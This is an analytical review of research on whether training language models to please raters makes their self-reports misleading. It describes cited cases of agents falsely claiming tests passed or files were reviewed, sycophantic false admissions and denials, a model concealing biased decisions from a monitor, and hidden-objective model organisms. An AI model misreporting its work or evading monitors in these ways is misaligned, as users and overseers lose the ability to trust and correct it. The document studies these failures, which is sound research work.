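# Whether AI models trained to please raters produce misleading self-reports

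## What a self-report is and the ways it can be false

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, partly by having people or other models rate its answers and training it towards the kind they prefer. Users, developers and safety researchers also ask these assistants about themselves, including what they did, why they did it and whether they are sure. A self-report is a model's answer to such a question, a statement about its own actions, reasons, knowledge, dispositions or inner states. The worry is that training a model to give answers raters like will also lead it to give self-reports that sound right whether or not they are true.

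Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can open files and run commands, to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. The programmer also tells it not to change the test files, which contain small programs that check whether the main program works. When the agent says it has finished, the programmer asks whether it ran the tests, why it changed the calendar file, and whether it broke the rule about test files. The agent replies that it ran the tests and they passed, that it changed the calendar file because the old code ignored time zones, and that it followed the rule.

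Each answer may be true, but the programmer probably did not watch the work and has little else to go on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports, sampled from real conversations between developers and coding agents, with the agents' own records. In 162 of the reports, or 37%, at least one claim was contradicted or not supported by the records. The 37% includes both kinds of claim, although an unsupported claim may still be true, as when an agent tests a fix in only one time zone and then writes that it works everywhere.

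### What could check each kind of report

Self-reports about actions, such as a coding agent's answer to "Did you run the tests?", are the easiest to check because the agent usually leaves a log of its commands. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes a check that compares the agent's last message with its command log and counts the runs in which the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any.

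Even with a log, it can be hard to tell whether a self-report is true. In one case from Yang and colleagues, an agent ran a code checker, filtered the output down to a line with the number of files checked, and told the user "All clean." The agent had run the check, but the filtered output gave it no basis for that verdict, and a later run found a formatting error. Another agent said that its fix was live and healthy, but the healthy result came from an older version of the software. The researchers could not resolve 56 of the 395 disputed claims they first collected, because the records did not show what state the work was in. Self-reports from a plain chatbot are harder to check than those from coding agents, since a chatbot that claims to have "double-checked" its answer may leave no record beyond the conversation.

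When asked why it edited the calendar file, the agent makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the old code ignored time zones, which the programmer can test. The second is that this fault led the agent to edit the file, which a command log can't show. The programmer could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, but that text does not always match what drove the answer. A better test would be to restore the original files, remove the time-zone fault, and run the agent again several times. If it still edits the calendar file, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

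A self-report can also be about what a model knew. Suppose the programmer asks whether the agent knew that the rule covered a helper file in the test folder. Someone can check whether the rule was in the agent's context. If it was, the agent had access to the information but may not have used it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and sometimes deny knowledge they have.

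There is a much better record for a few narrow kinds of knowledge. A language model assigns a probability to any string of words, so researchers can measure whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, then ask it which of the two is grammatical. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes this comparison for 21 open models. It also requires a model's answers to predict that model's probabilities better than a near-identical model's answers predict them. Without this requirement, a model would appear to have knowledge of itself just by answering questions about English grammar correctly.

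A disposition is what the agent would do in some situation, such as whether it would edit a test file if there were no other way to finish. Testing this is straightforward but expensive, because it means creating the situation many times and counting how often the agent does it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reviews studies in which models learned a policy during training that no one had described to them, and could sometimes describe it afterwards. It also reviews doubts about how much this proves, since a model may describe its own habits correctly by general inference, as an outsider might.

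Reports about inner states are the hardest to check. If the programmer asks whether the agent felt unsure while it was editing, no log records the answer. Researchers can create a record by intervening on the model. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters the numbers that carry the network's processing, keeps the visible text the same, and tests whether the model's report changes. This works for states that an experimenter has planted, but nobody yet has a comparable record for states that arise on their own during ordinary work.

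Researchers also disagree about what counts as a report of an inner state. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between the state and the content of the report. One of its test cases is temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can guess its temperature by rereading what it has just written and judging how wild the prose is. The temperature did cause that report, but only through text that anyone else could have read. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* therefore requires that the influence not pass through the model's written output. This stricter condition seems right for the programmer's purposes, since a self-report that only restates the visible text gives the programmer no further information.

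### How preference training works

Preference training is any training that moves a model towards answers that raters prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) outlines the usual procedure, which starts with a model already trained on good example answers and then runs roughly as follows.

1. The model writes two or more different answers to the same request.
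2. A rater compares them and picks the better one.
3. Developers collect a large number of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict what raters will prefer and expresses the prediction as a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

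Raters never see most of the answers that shape the finished model. The reward model scores those answers instead, based on whatever it has learned of the raters' preferences and oversights.

During training, the coding agent writes two closing messages for the same piece of work. One reads "Fixed, and all tests pass," and the other reads "I changed the calendar file but could not get the tests to run." A rater who opens the command log can reward whichever message is true, but one who sees only the messages has to judge them by how they read. Whether a self-report is true therefore affects training only if somebody or something checks it.

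Developers also use language models as raters, sometimes called autoraters or judges, and the same point applies to them. Some inspect files and logs, but Yang and colleagues report from earlier work that others can rely on surface signs such as confident closing language.

Some reinforcement learning doesn't use human preferences. On coding tasks, the reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether the program passes a hidden set of tests. Commercial models commonly go through several kinds of training, and researchers can't tell from a false statement alone which kind produced it. This makes it much harder to establish why models misreport than whether they do.

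### Four sources of a false report

Suppose the agent tells the programmer that it ran the tests when it did not. This could happen in at least four ways.

It could be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false, to another person, intending that person to believe it. Two of these conditions matter here. The belief condition protects the honest mistake. A politician who announces that the enemy has terrible weapons, and believes it, is wrong without being a liar. The intent condition is more contested. *Lying and Deception*, a philosophy article, records that several philosophers now think an intention to deceive is unnecessary. Research on language models mostly drops it too, since a model's intentions are even harder to establish than its beliefs.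 A lie, in this working sense, is a false statement by a speaker that believes it to be false. So the agent lies if it has registered that the tests never ran and says otherwise. (The traditional definition also covers a speaker who says something true by accident while believing it false. That is a fault in the speaker, but the report itself comes out correct.)

Sycophantic agreement is a different kind of false report, in which the agent endorses what the user believes or wants to hear even when it is false. The programmer writes "you ran the tests, right?" and the agent says yes because the question suggested that answer. *Low-Cost Assays* tested something close to this, in scenarios where a user insists on a claim that the project's own documentation contradicts. In six replies each, Claude Code, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 never silently went along with the false claim, while Codex and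 Gemini 3.5 Flash did so every time. The sample is tiny, and the claims were about the project rather than the agent's own conduct. Still, the spread suggests that sycophancy varies a lot between products and is not a fixed property of language models.

In confabulation, the speaker gives a plausible account without access to the facts it claims to describe, and without believing the account to be false. In DeVilling's example, a user asks a model with no clock for the time in Tokyo, and it answers 3:47 PM. When the user points out that it has no clock, the model apologises and agrees that it could not have known the time. People do something similar. *Latent Introspection* (2026) includes a background text on human introspection that mentions experiments in which someone switched the thing a participant had chosen. Many participants missed the switch, and some gave reasons for a choice they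 had never made. An AI agent confabulates if its early commands have dropped out of the text it can still read and it reports running the tests because that is what usually happens.

The last source is a script learned in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* notes that a model may describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting anything. (The transformer is the standard design for such models.) That phrase is true, but a script can be accurate for years and still carry no information about the model's present condition. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a more serious case. Models sometimes deny abilities they plainly have in other settings, probably because they were trained to refuse certain requests, and it is unclear whether they are aware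 of having these abilities. "I always run the tests before I finish" could also be a learned script.

These four categories can overlap. A single statement can't be both a lie and a confabulation, because the two differ in what the speaker believes. Sycophancy and scripts describe where the words came from, so either can accompany a lie or a confabulation. For example, an agent that agrees with the programmer despite having registered that the tests never ran is being sycophantic and lying. If it agrees because the programmer's confidence is the only evidence it has left, it is being sycophantic and confabulating.

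### Hard cases for the belief condition

Whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and a language model's beliefs are hard to determine. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives the example of a model that its developers have trained to say the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It would give the same answer if it had come to believe the claim, or if it had learned to say "green" as a reflex when asked about the sky, with no belief involved.

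One way to tell them apart might be to check whether the model acts on the belief when nobody is asking about it. Cooney and colleagues built several model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. One kind acts on the belief that the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but, when asked directly, says it has no information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the grammar can mark the speaker's gender, the first version uses the feminine form. On tasks outside its training that drew on the belief indirectly like this, the better of two base models acted on the belief 78% of the time and the other 60%. Perfect scores were unlikely because the belief was relevant to the tasks but not necessary for them. This is decent evidence of a belief, and much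 more than the researchers found for most of the seven families of earlier model organisms they surveyed. In some of those families, models described as lying may not have held any belief that contradicted what they said.

The method is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers who show that a model believes the opposite of what it says have already detected a lie, so they can build test cases only from lies that leave some detectable sign.

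Context can also make it hard to tell whether a false statement is dishonest. Smith and colleagues discuss a test in which the prompt casts a model as a secret agent with a security breach to hide, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and added stage directions about its ramrod posture. The test scores this as dishonest, but it reads much more like fiction, and an actor who delivers a false line is not lying to the audience. When the researchers told the model in such scenarios to stop role-playing, it nearly always did so and identified itself correctly.

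Then they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to dissuade. They conclude that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but sincere. They report that the wording "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect, which suggests that Gemini was not merely obeying its instructions, though a model might also follow an instruction more stubbornly when it is phrased as a fact.

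Whether a false statement counts as a lie also depends on where the model must hold the contrary belief. Cooney and colleagues require that the model know it is lying in the context where it lies, whereas some earlier researchers counted a statement as a lie if the model held the contrary belief in any context. The agent whose early commands have dropped out of view will correctly say that the tests never ran if it is shown the full log in a fresh conversation. Its earlier answer was therefore a lie under the looser rule but not under the stricter one, which seems closer to what people mean by the word.

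DeVilling rejects this whole discussion on the ground that language models have no beliefs, and proposes to judge only whether a model's assertions have the backing they appear to have. Smith and colleagues allow that a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having one predicts its behaviour. This second view at least gives researchers something to measure, and it suits coding agents well because their actions can be compared with their statements. If an agent reports that all tests pass and then adds a line that skips the failing one, its actions fit poorly with its report. When a chatbot contradicts itself, researchers have only two statements and no obvious way to choose between them.

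### Misleading without intent

We can call a report misleading without settling any of this, because "misleading", unlike "lie", describes a statement's effect on the person who relies on it rather than the speaker.

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect can mislead birds only by its shape. A dog that has learned that whining at the door gets it into the garden will also whine when it doesn't need to go out. This fools its owner, but the dog may have no idea what the owner is thinking. A poker player bluffs to influence what the other player thinks. Most false self-reports from today's models could plausibly be like the dog's whining. If the message "all tests pass" has tended to earn high scores, training will make it more frequent, and this doesn't require the model to represent a programmer whom it is fooling.

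Smith and colleagues discuss a loan-screening experiment in which the reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's written summaries. The trained model learned to summarise disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which concealed the real basis of the decision from the monitor. The model may have planned this deliberately, or it may have developed a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex but say that finding out would take further investigation.

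DeVilling draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between the liar, who must keep track of the truth in order to hide it, and the bullshitter, who does not care what is true. DeVilling argues that the structure of preference training produces bullshit. The essay contains no measurements, but the category is useful because it describes speech that is systematically misleading without involving a belief or a plan.

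True statements can also mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She truthfully answers that her former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks, although she went out with him last night. Omissions can mislead too. *Low-Cost Assays* counts runs in which an agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it. The traditional definition of lying requires a statement, so this omission isn't a lie, even though the programmer has lost files.

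The distinction between a habit and strategic deception matters mainly because the remedies differ, even though the programmer is equally badly off in both cases. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure a habit such as sycophancy from behaviour and train against it in the usual way, whereas a model that deceives strategically might work out that it is being tested and behave well during the test.

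### False denials and false admissions

The agent can answer the third question, whether it broke the rule, falsely in two ways. If it edited a test file and says it did not, that is a false denial. If it left the test files alone but apologizes for changing one, perhaps after the programmer's second angry message, that is a false admission, which in criminal cases is called a false confession. Most of the worry about dishonest models concerns denial, but an admission that seems to hurt the model is not necessarily honest, because a model trained to please may have nothing to lose by agreeing with an accuser.

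Answers collected by Cooney and colleagues show why false admissions and false denials should be counted separately. They asked about twenty yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and training to Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that is old by 2026 standards, and to a model organism with a hidden objective of exploiting the biases of reward models. The ordinary Llama got four answers wrong, all false admissions. For instance, it claimed to have a goal that it was not supposed to disclose to users. The model organism got nine wrong, of which eight were false denials and one was a false admission that it had a secret plan to take over the world. It said yes when asked if it had "a hidden objective" but no when asked if it had "a secret objective".

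These numbers are small, and at least one label is debatable. The researchers marked it as false when the ordinary Llama said that it aims at whatever it believes reward models rate highly, but a sceptic might call that a reasonable description of a model trained on ratings. The pattern is still clear enough. An error count alone would rank the ordinary model as more reliable and would miss that all its errors were false admissions, so its "yes" answers are the ones to distrust. It would also be a poor guide for training, because a change that makes a model more likely to say yes will reduce its false denials but add to its false admissions, and its overall accuracy may stay the same.

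## Why rewarding satisfying answers can favour false reports

Suppose the agent left the test files alone, and the programmer writes, "You edited a test file, didn't you?" An apology with a promise to restore the file reads well, while a truthful "No, I didn't" can sound defensive. If raters compare the two replies without opening the log, and most pick the apology, training will push the agent towards confessing to something it did not do.

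The general argument has four premises.

1. Raters prefer some features of a self-report, such as confidence or agreement with the user, whether or not the report is true.
2. The reward model learns this preference from the ratings.
3. Training against the reward model makes answers with those features more common.
4. Raters often can't check a self-report, so little in the ratings pulls the other way.

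If all four premises hold, preference training can make false self-reports more common. The argument can apply even when raters are careful, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is, and each premise fails in some settings.

### What raters reward besides truth

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reviews studies of which features of an answer raise its ratings. Automatic graders built to mimic human judgement give higher scores to longer answers. People overestimate how factual assertive answers are, and they prefer answers that agree with the user. A coding agent's closing message can have all of these features, with a long list of completed steps, no hedging, and a "yes, as you asked" at the top.

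*Machine Bullshit* (2025) extends the list beyond agreement to empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). DeVilling adds that raters mark down answers that admit ignorance. If a user asks when a package will arrive, a model with no access to shipping records gets a higher rating for "3–5 business days" than for "I can't see that."

Telling raters to put accuracy first would help where they can tell what is accurate, but it would not give them any more evidence to judge by. In the finding about assertive answers, raters were already judging factuality, and the tone of the answers misled them.

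The premise requires only that raters give some weight to agreement, even if they also value truth. An earlier study of human preference data, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia cite in the work discussed below, found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness.

### From ratings to a reward model

Noise in the ratings is unlikely to drown out any preference raters have for satisfying answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who gave a minimal greeting, "How can I help you today?", scores of 10, 50 and 100. Developers can learn little from such scores, but errors of this kind have no consistent direction, so they tend to cancel out as more ratings are collected.

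A preference that many raters share does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which 20% of ratings come from people whose judgement has shifted, making them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall preference for that kind of answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, however many ratings the developers collect. If raters work under the same conditions and therefore err together, the shift stays the same size but becomes harder to measure. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones.

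Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration. They suspect that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain alters preference ratings. Their arithmetic doesn't depend on that hypothesis, though, and would apply equally if raters shared a liking for apologies.

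There is better evidence that reward models pick up a preference for agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user objected to the model's answer ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" prompts and similar across three reward models, the largest of which has about 7 billion parameters.

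So on most prompts these reward models gave higher scores to corrections. Even the 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of answers, and they warn that a reward model might score an encouraging tone highly whatever the content. The questions were also about general knowledge, such as whether muscle can turn into fat. Among the prompts the paper prints, the closest to a self-report is "What is your favorite color?", to which the user suggests blue. The experiment therefore supports the premise for agreement in general, but extending it to self-reports is an inference.

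### How training enlarges a small preference

A slight preference in the reward model affects users only once developers train against it. That training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with, the base model. Shapira and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which training finds the best possible balance between high scores and this penalty. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is then:

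**base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z**

Here β (beta) measures how strongly training favours reward, exp is the exponential function, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore starts from the base model's answers and makes each one more or less likely according to its score.

Suppose each answer is marked 1 if it shows a particular behaviour, such as admitting a fault, and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the frequency of the behaviour by the covariance between this mark and exp(β × reward), divided by Z. The covariance is calculated over the base model's answers, and it is positive when the two quantities tend to be high together. So training makes admissions more common exactly when the base model's admissions have a higher average exp(β × reward) than its other answers.

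When β is small, comparing average rewards is enough. If admissions score higher on average than denials, a little training makes admissions more common. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the mean reward gap, and they measured it in their experiment with 128 answers.

In an invented example, a model that is falsely accused of a fault admits to it 20% of the time before preference training. The reward model scores every admission 1 unit higher than every denial. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the usual way to relate differences in reward to people's choices, raters would produce this gap if they preferred the admission 73% of the time.

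The odds of a false admission start at 1 to 4, and training multiplies them by exp(β). At β = 1 they become about 2.7 to 4, so the model admits the fault 40.5% of the time. At β = 2 they become about 7.4 to 4, and the rate reaches 64.9%, so a moderate preference among raters has made the false admission the model's usual answer. The covariance formula gives the same result. At β = 1 the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72, or about 0.27, and Z is 1.34, so the rate rises by 20.5 percentage points.

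The result depends heavily on the starting rate. If the model admits to false accusations only 1% of the time at first, the same gap raises that rate to just 6.9% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues note that the change is proportional to the share of base answers that show the behaviour multiplied by the share that don't. This product is close to zero when the base model nearly always answers the same way, which is a good reason to expect that an agent that can see a clear log will mostly keep giving correct reports. There is less reason to expect this when the model has little evidence, as when it is asked about early commands it can no longer see or whether it felt unsure, because a base model might easily answer such questions either way.

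Stronger training can also reverse the direction, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which agreeing answers always score moderately well, while corrections usually score badly but occasionally score extremely well. Mild training makes agreement more common, but strong training makes corrections more common. For the accused agent, one of the rare corrections that score extremely well might be a denial that quotes the relevant lines of the log. But a rater who can't see the log can't tell whether the quotation is real.

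### Choosing the best of several answers

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for this method. The frequency of a behaviour changes by N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of base answers that score no higher than the given answer. As N grows, only answers near the top of the ranking keep much weight.

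With N = 4 in the invented example, the system returns an admission whenever at least one of the four answers is one. The chance that all four are denials is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the system returns a false admission 59% of the time. The size of the reward gap doesn't affect this figure, because the system simply picks the answer that ranks first. If raters preferred admissions just 51% of the time, and the reward model reproduced that preference perfectly, the figure would still be 59%. In practice, the scores of admissions and denials would overlap, and the figure would be lower.

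Shapira and colleagues tested best-of-N selection, in which a reward model picks the highest-scoring of N answers, on their factual questions. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often where the reward model had scored agreement higher on average, and less often where it had scored correction higher. Any selection by score should have roughly this effect, but the researchers measured the difference in average scores on one model's answers and found that it predicted another model's behaviour. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. That comparison bears more directly on the effects of training, but it involves only one pair of models.

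### When raters see only part of the work

Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies to any preference the reward model learns. Self-reports are a special case because the person rating them often can't see what happened.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages by redirecting them. If two installations fail and the assistant hides the error in only one, a rater who takes the absence of an error message as a good sign will prefer the one with the hidden error. Training on that choice teaches the assistant to hide errors.

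Lang and colleagues distinguish how good the work is from how good the rater believes it to be. Under ordinary RLHF, the model learns to maximise the rater's belief. They prove that if this makes the work worse than it could have been, and what the rater sees is a fixed function of the state of the work, then the model has done at least one of two things. It may have increased the rater's tendency to overestimate the work, which they call deceptive inflation, or it may have given up some real performance to make a better impression, which they call overjustification.

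The theorem doesn't quite cover self-reports. Lang and colleagues assume that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the work. They set aside cases in which an AI tells the rater how things went, such as their example of an AI that manages someone's savings and falsely assures the owner that they are growing. Self-reporting probably makes the problem worse, since writing "the installation succeeded" takes less effort than hiding an error message.

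More suspicious raters would help. Lang and colleagues show that the difference between appearance and reality would disappear if a rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call this unrealistic. A simpler kind of suspicion, such as marking down every message that claims success, would also penalise agents that did run the tests.

Raters catch some errors, and punishing those errors severely might be enough to keep training from favouring false reports. Shapira and colleagues' analysis gives this idea some support. When the reward model can fit the ratings exactly, whether agreeing answers get a higher mean reward than correcting ones depends on raters' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Near-certain choices have a large effect on this average, so a few cases where raters almost always reject the agreeing answer can outweigh many where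 they mildly prefer it.

Suppose that nine out of ten false admissions are plausible, and that raters prefer each of these to an honest denial 60% of the time. The tenth names a file that doesn't exist, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. Raters still prefer the false admission in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of that preference are slightly negative. The mean reward gap between admission and denial is negative too, so punishing false admissions seems to have worked when judged by that average.

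But it has worked only for the mildest training. With the same scores at β = 1, false admissions still rise from 20% to about 25%. Training almost eliminates those that name a non-existent file but makes plausible ones more common.

Random checks against the log would avoid this, because a well-written false admission would be as likely to be caught as a clumsy one. If raters prefer false admissions 73% of the time when they don't check, and always reject them when they do, checking slightly under a third of the comparisons would cancel the preference. The reward model would also need access to the log. With only the conversation as input, it may be unable to distinguish a true admission from a false one, and would then give both the same score.

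### Rewards that a program can check

Hidden tests often supply a coding agent's reward. A confident tone can't affect their results, but the tests usually don't check what the agent writes about its code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for an entire run. If the code passes, training reinforces everything the agent did along the way, including any false statement in its closing message.

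Automatic checks can also reward a false statement directly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "correct", or it could answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the function fails. A program can verify that the function fails on that input, but tests can't fully verify "correct", because a function may pass every test and still contain a bug. The training therefore rewarded "correct" without a check, and rewarded "buggy" only when the function failed on the supplied input.

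When a function is buggy, a model that calls it correct always receives b, the reward for an unverified "correct". A model that honestly tries to show the bug receives p × r on average, where r is the reward for a working example of the bug and p is the model's success rate at finding one. One coding model succeeded 73.5% of the time before training, so if b and r were equal, it would receive more reward on average by calling buggy functions correct.

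Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven set-ups covering logic puzzles, code and grade-school mathematics. When p × r was greater than b, no run ended with honesty collapsed. When it was smaller, honesty usually collapsed, although some models improved at the honest task quickly enough to recover. After one such collapse on the logic puzzles, a simple classifier could still identify the right answer from the model's internal activity. This suggests that the false verdicts did not come from a loss of information, but it does not show that the model believed the opposite of what it wrote.

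Rewarding fault-finding too heavily caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, the two coding models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, and called most of the rest buggy. Developers who generously reward admissions of fault to reduce false denials should likewise expect false admissions. The models in this experiment judged other people's code and were far smaller than commercial ones, but an agent reporting on its own work would face the same incentive.

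Rewarding only verified answers kept the models at least 90% honest on the logic puzzles, where a program could verify both verdicts. Developers who have a log of an agent's commands can likewise reward only verified reports of its actions, but they can't use the log to verify its stated reasons.

### How the asker's expectations set the direction

In the invented example, raters preferred admissions, but the mathematics would be the same if they preferred denials. Shapira and colleagues define agreement relative to the view the user expresses, and they note that a reward model can favour agreement on both sides of a dispute when different users take different sides. For self-reports, this predicts that a model's false reports will tend to match what the person asking expects to hear.

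If training rewards satisfying answers, an agent's false reports should tend to match what the user seems to expect. Given the same log, the same agent should make more false admissions to a programmer who writes "You edited a test file, didn't you?" and more false claims of success to a customer who writes "All finished? I'm shipping it tonight". If a learned script caused the errors instead, they would be much the same whoever asked. An agent that lied to protect itself would deny faults to the programmer as well. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reversing the accusation and leaving the log unchanged.

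There is fairly good evidence that customers get false claims of success from AI models. Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models tasks that required reviewing a set of files, then compared their final reports with their logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more likely to disclose the gap. The prompts contained no opinion for the agent to echo, but someone who asks for a full review presumably hopes to hear that it is complete.

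It is less clear that training on satisfying answers caused this behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suggest that finishing an easy task and saying that it is finished usually go together, but that a long and tedious task takes much more effort to finish, while claiming to have finished it still takes little. If graders then give a model a lower score for admitting a gap than for claiming completeness, they penalise honesty. The researchers didn't test this, and they offer another explanation in which no grader rewards a false claim. If a model always completed its tasks in training, it might have learned to claim completion without learning that the claim depends on doing the work.

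Two pieces of second-hand evidence favour the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. They also cite *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) for evidence that reinforcement learning can make models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes making them less honest. Experiments with people are needed to answer the separate question of whether trained models mislead human evaluators.

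There is less evidence about accusers. Smyth and colleagues included no accuser. Shapira and colleagues' "Are you sure?" prompts come closest, and they produced slightly more agreement in the reward scores, but backing down on a trivia question is very different from confessing to misconduct. The model in DeVilling's clock example gave a time to a user who wanted one and apologised to a user who objected. The apology was accurate, so the example fits both a model that tells people what they want to hear and one that noticed its mistake.

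This prediction depends on the rater, who may not be the person asking. A hired rater who reads an accusation might not share the accuser's certainty. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that reward models learn more sycophancy when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, since agreeing with the user then also means agreeing with the rater. If they are right, chatbots' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons could be a particularly poor source of training data on self-reports, because a user who is convinced that the agent broke a rule will probably give a true denial a thumbs-down.

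### Why penalising all agreement would suppress true admissions

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than in the base model. In the invented example, that penalty is 1 unit, which cancels the reward for admitting and brings false admissions back to 20%. The penalty doesn't remove the false admissions that the base model made before training.

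They prove that their model stays closest to the result of ordinary training of all the models that meet this condition. They haven't tested the penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and training may produce answers that agree without triggering the detector.

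Self-reports are also harder to check. Developers know the answer to a trivia question, so they can tell when the user is wrong, but they often don't know whether an accusation against an agent is true. They might be tempted to penalise an agent whenever it agrees with an accusation, even a true one.

Suppose again that, before training, the model in the invented example admits real faults 80% of the time and accepts false accusations 20% of the time. Admissions still earn 1 extra unit of reward whether or not they are true, and β is 2. The table shows the error rates after training if developers apply the same penalty to every admission.

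| Penalty on every admission | False admissions when the model is innocent | False denials when the model is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 3.3% |
| 1 unit | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 units | 3.3% | 64.9% |

Without a penalty, the model rarely denies a real fault but usually admits to faults it didn't commit. With a penalty of 2 units, it rarely makes a false admission but denies about two-thirds of its real faults. If developers could apply a 1-unit penalty only when an accusation is false, false admissions would fall to 20% and false denials would stay at 3.3%. For the programmer's accusation, they would have to check the command log to see whether the agent had edited a test file.

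## Whether preference training has been shown to mislead people

To test whether preference training makes a model mislead people, researchers need versions of the model from before and after training, questions with known answers, and judges who don't know which of the model's answers are right. One well-known study meets these conditions, but a later re-examination of its code undermined much of the study. Evidence from commercial chatbots is more realistic but harder to trace to training.

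All of this evidence concerns answers to reading questions, programming problems or requests for personal advice. None of these researchers measured whether a model's statements about its own actions were true, so any conclusion about self-reports has to be inferred from their findings.

### Human evaluators before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small models of about 7 billion parameters each and paid people to judge the models' output.

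On the reading task, one model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the programming task, the other model wrote Python programs to solve algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

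For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to predict people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

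In the main study, 35 evaluators judged the reading answers and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. Neither group knew which answers came from the trained version. The reading evaluators could see the passage but had only 3 minutes per question. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted as correct |
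|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
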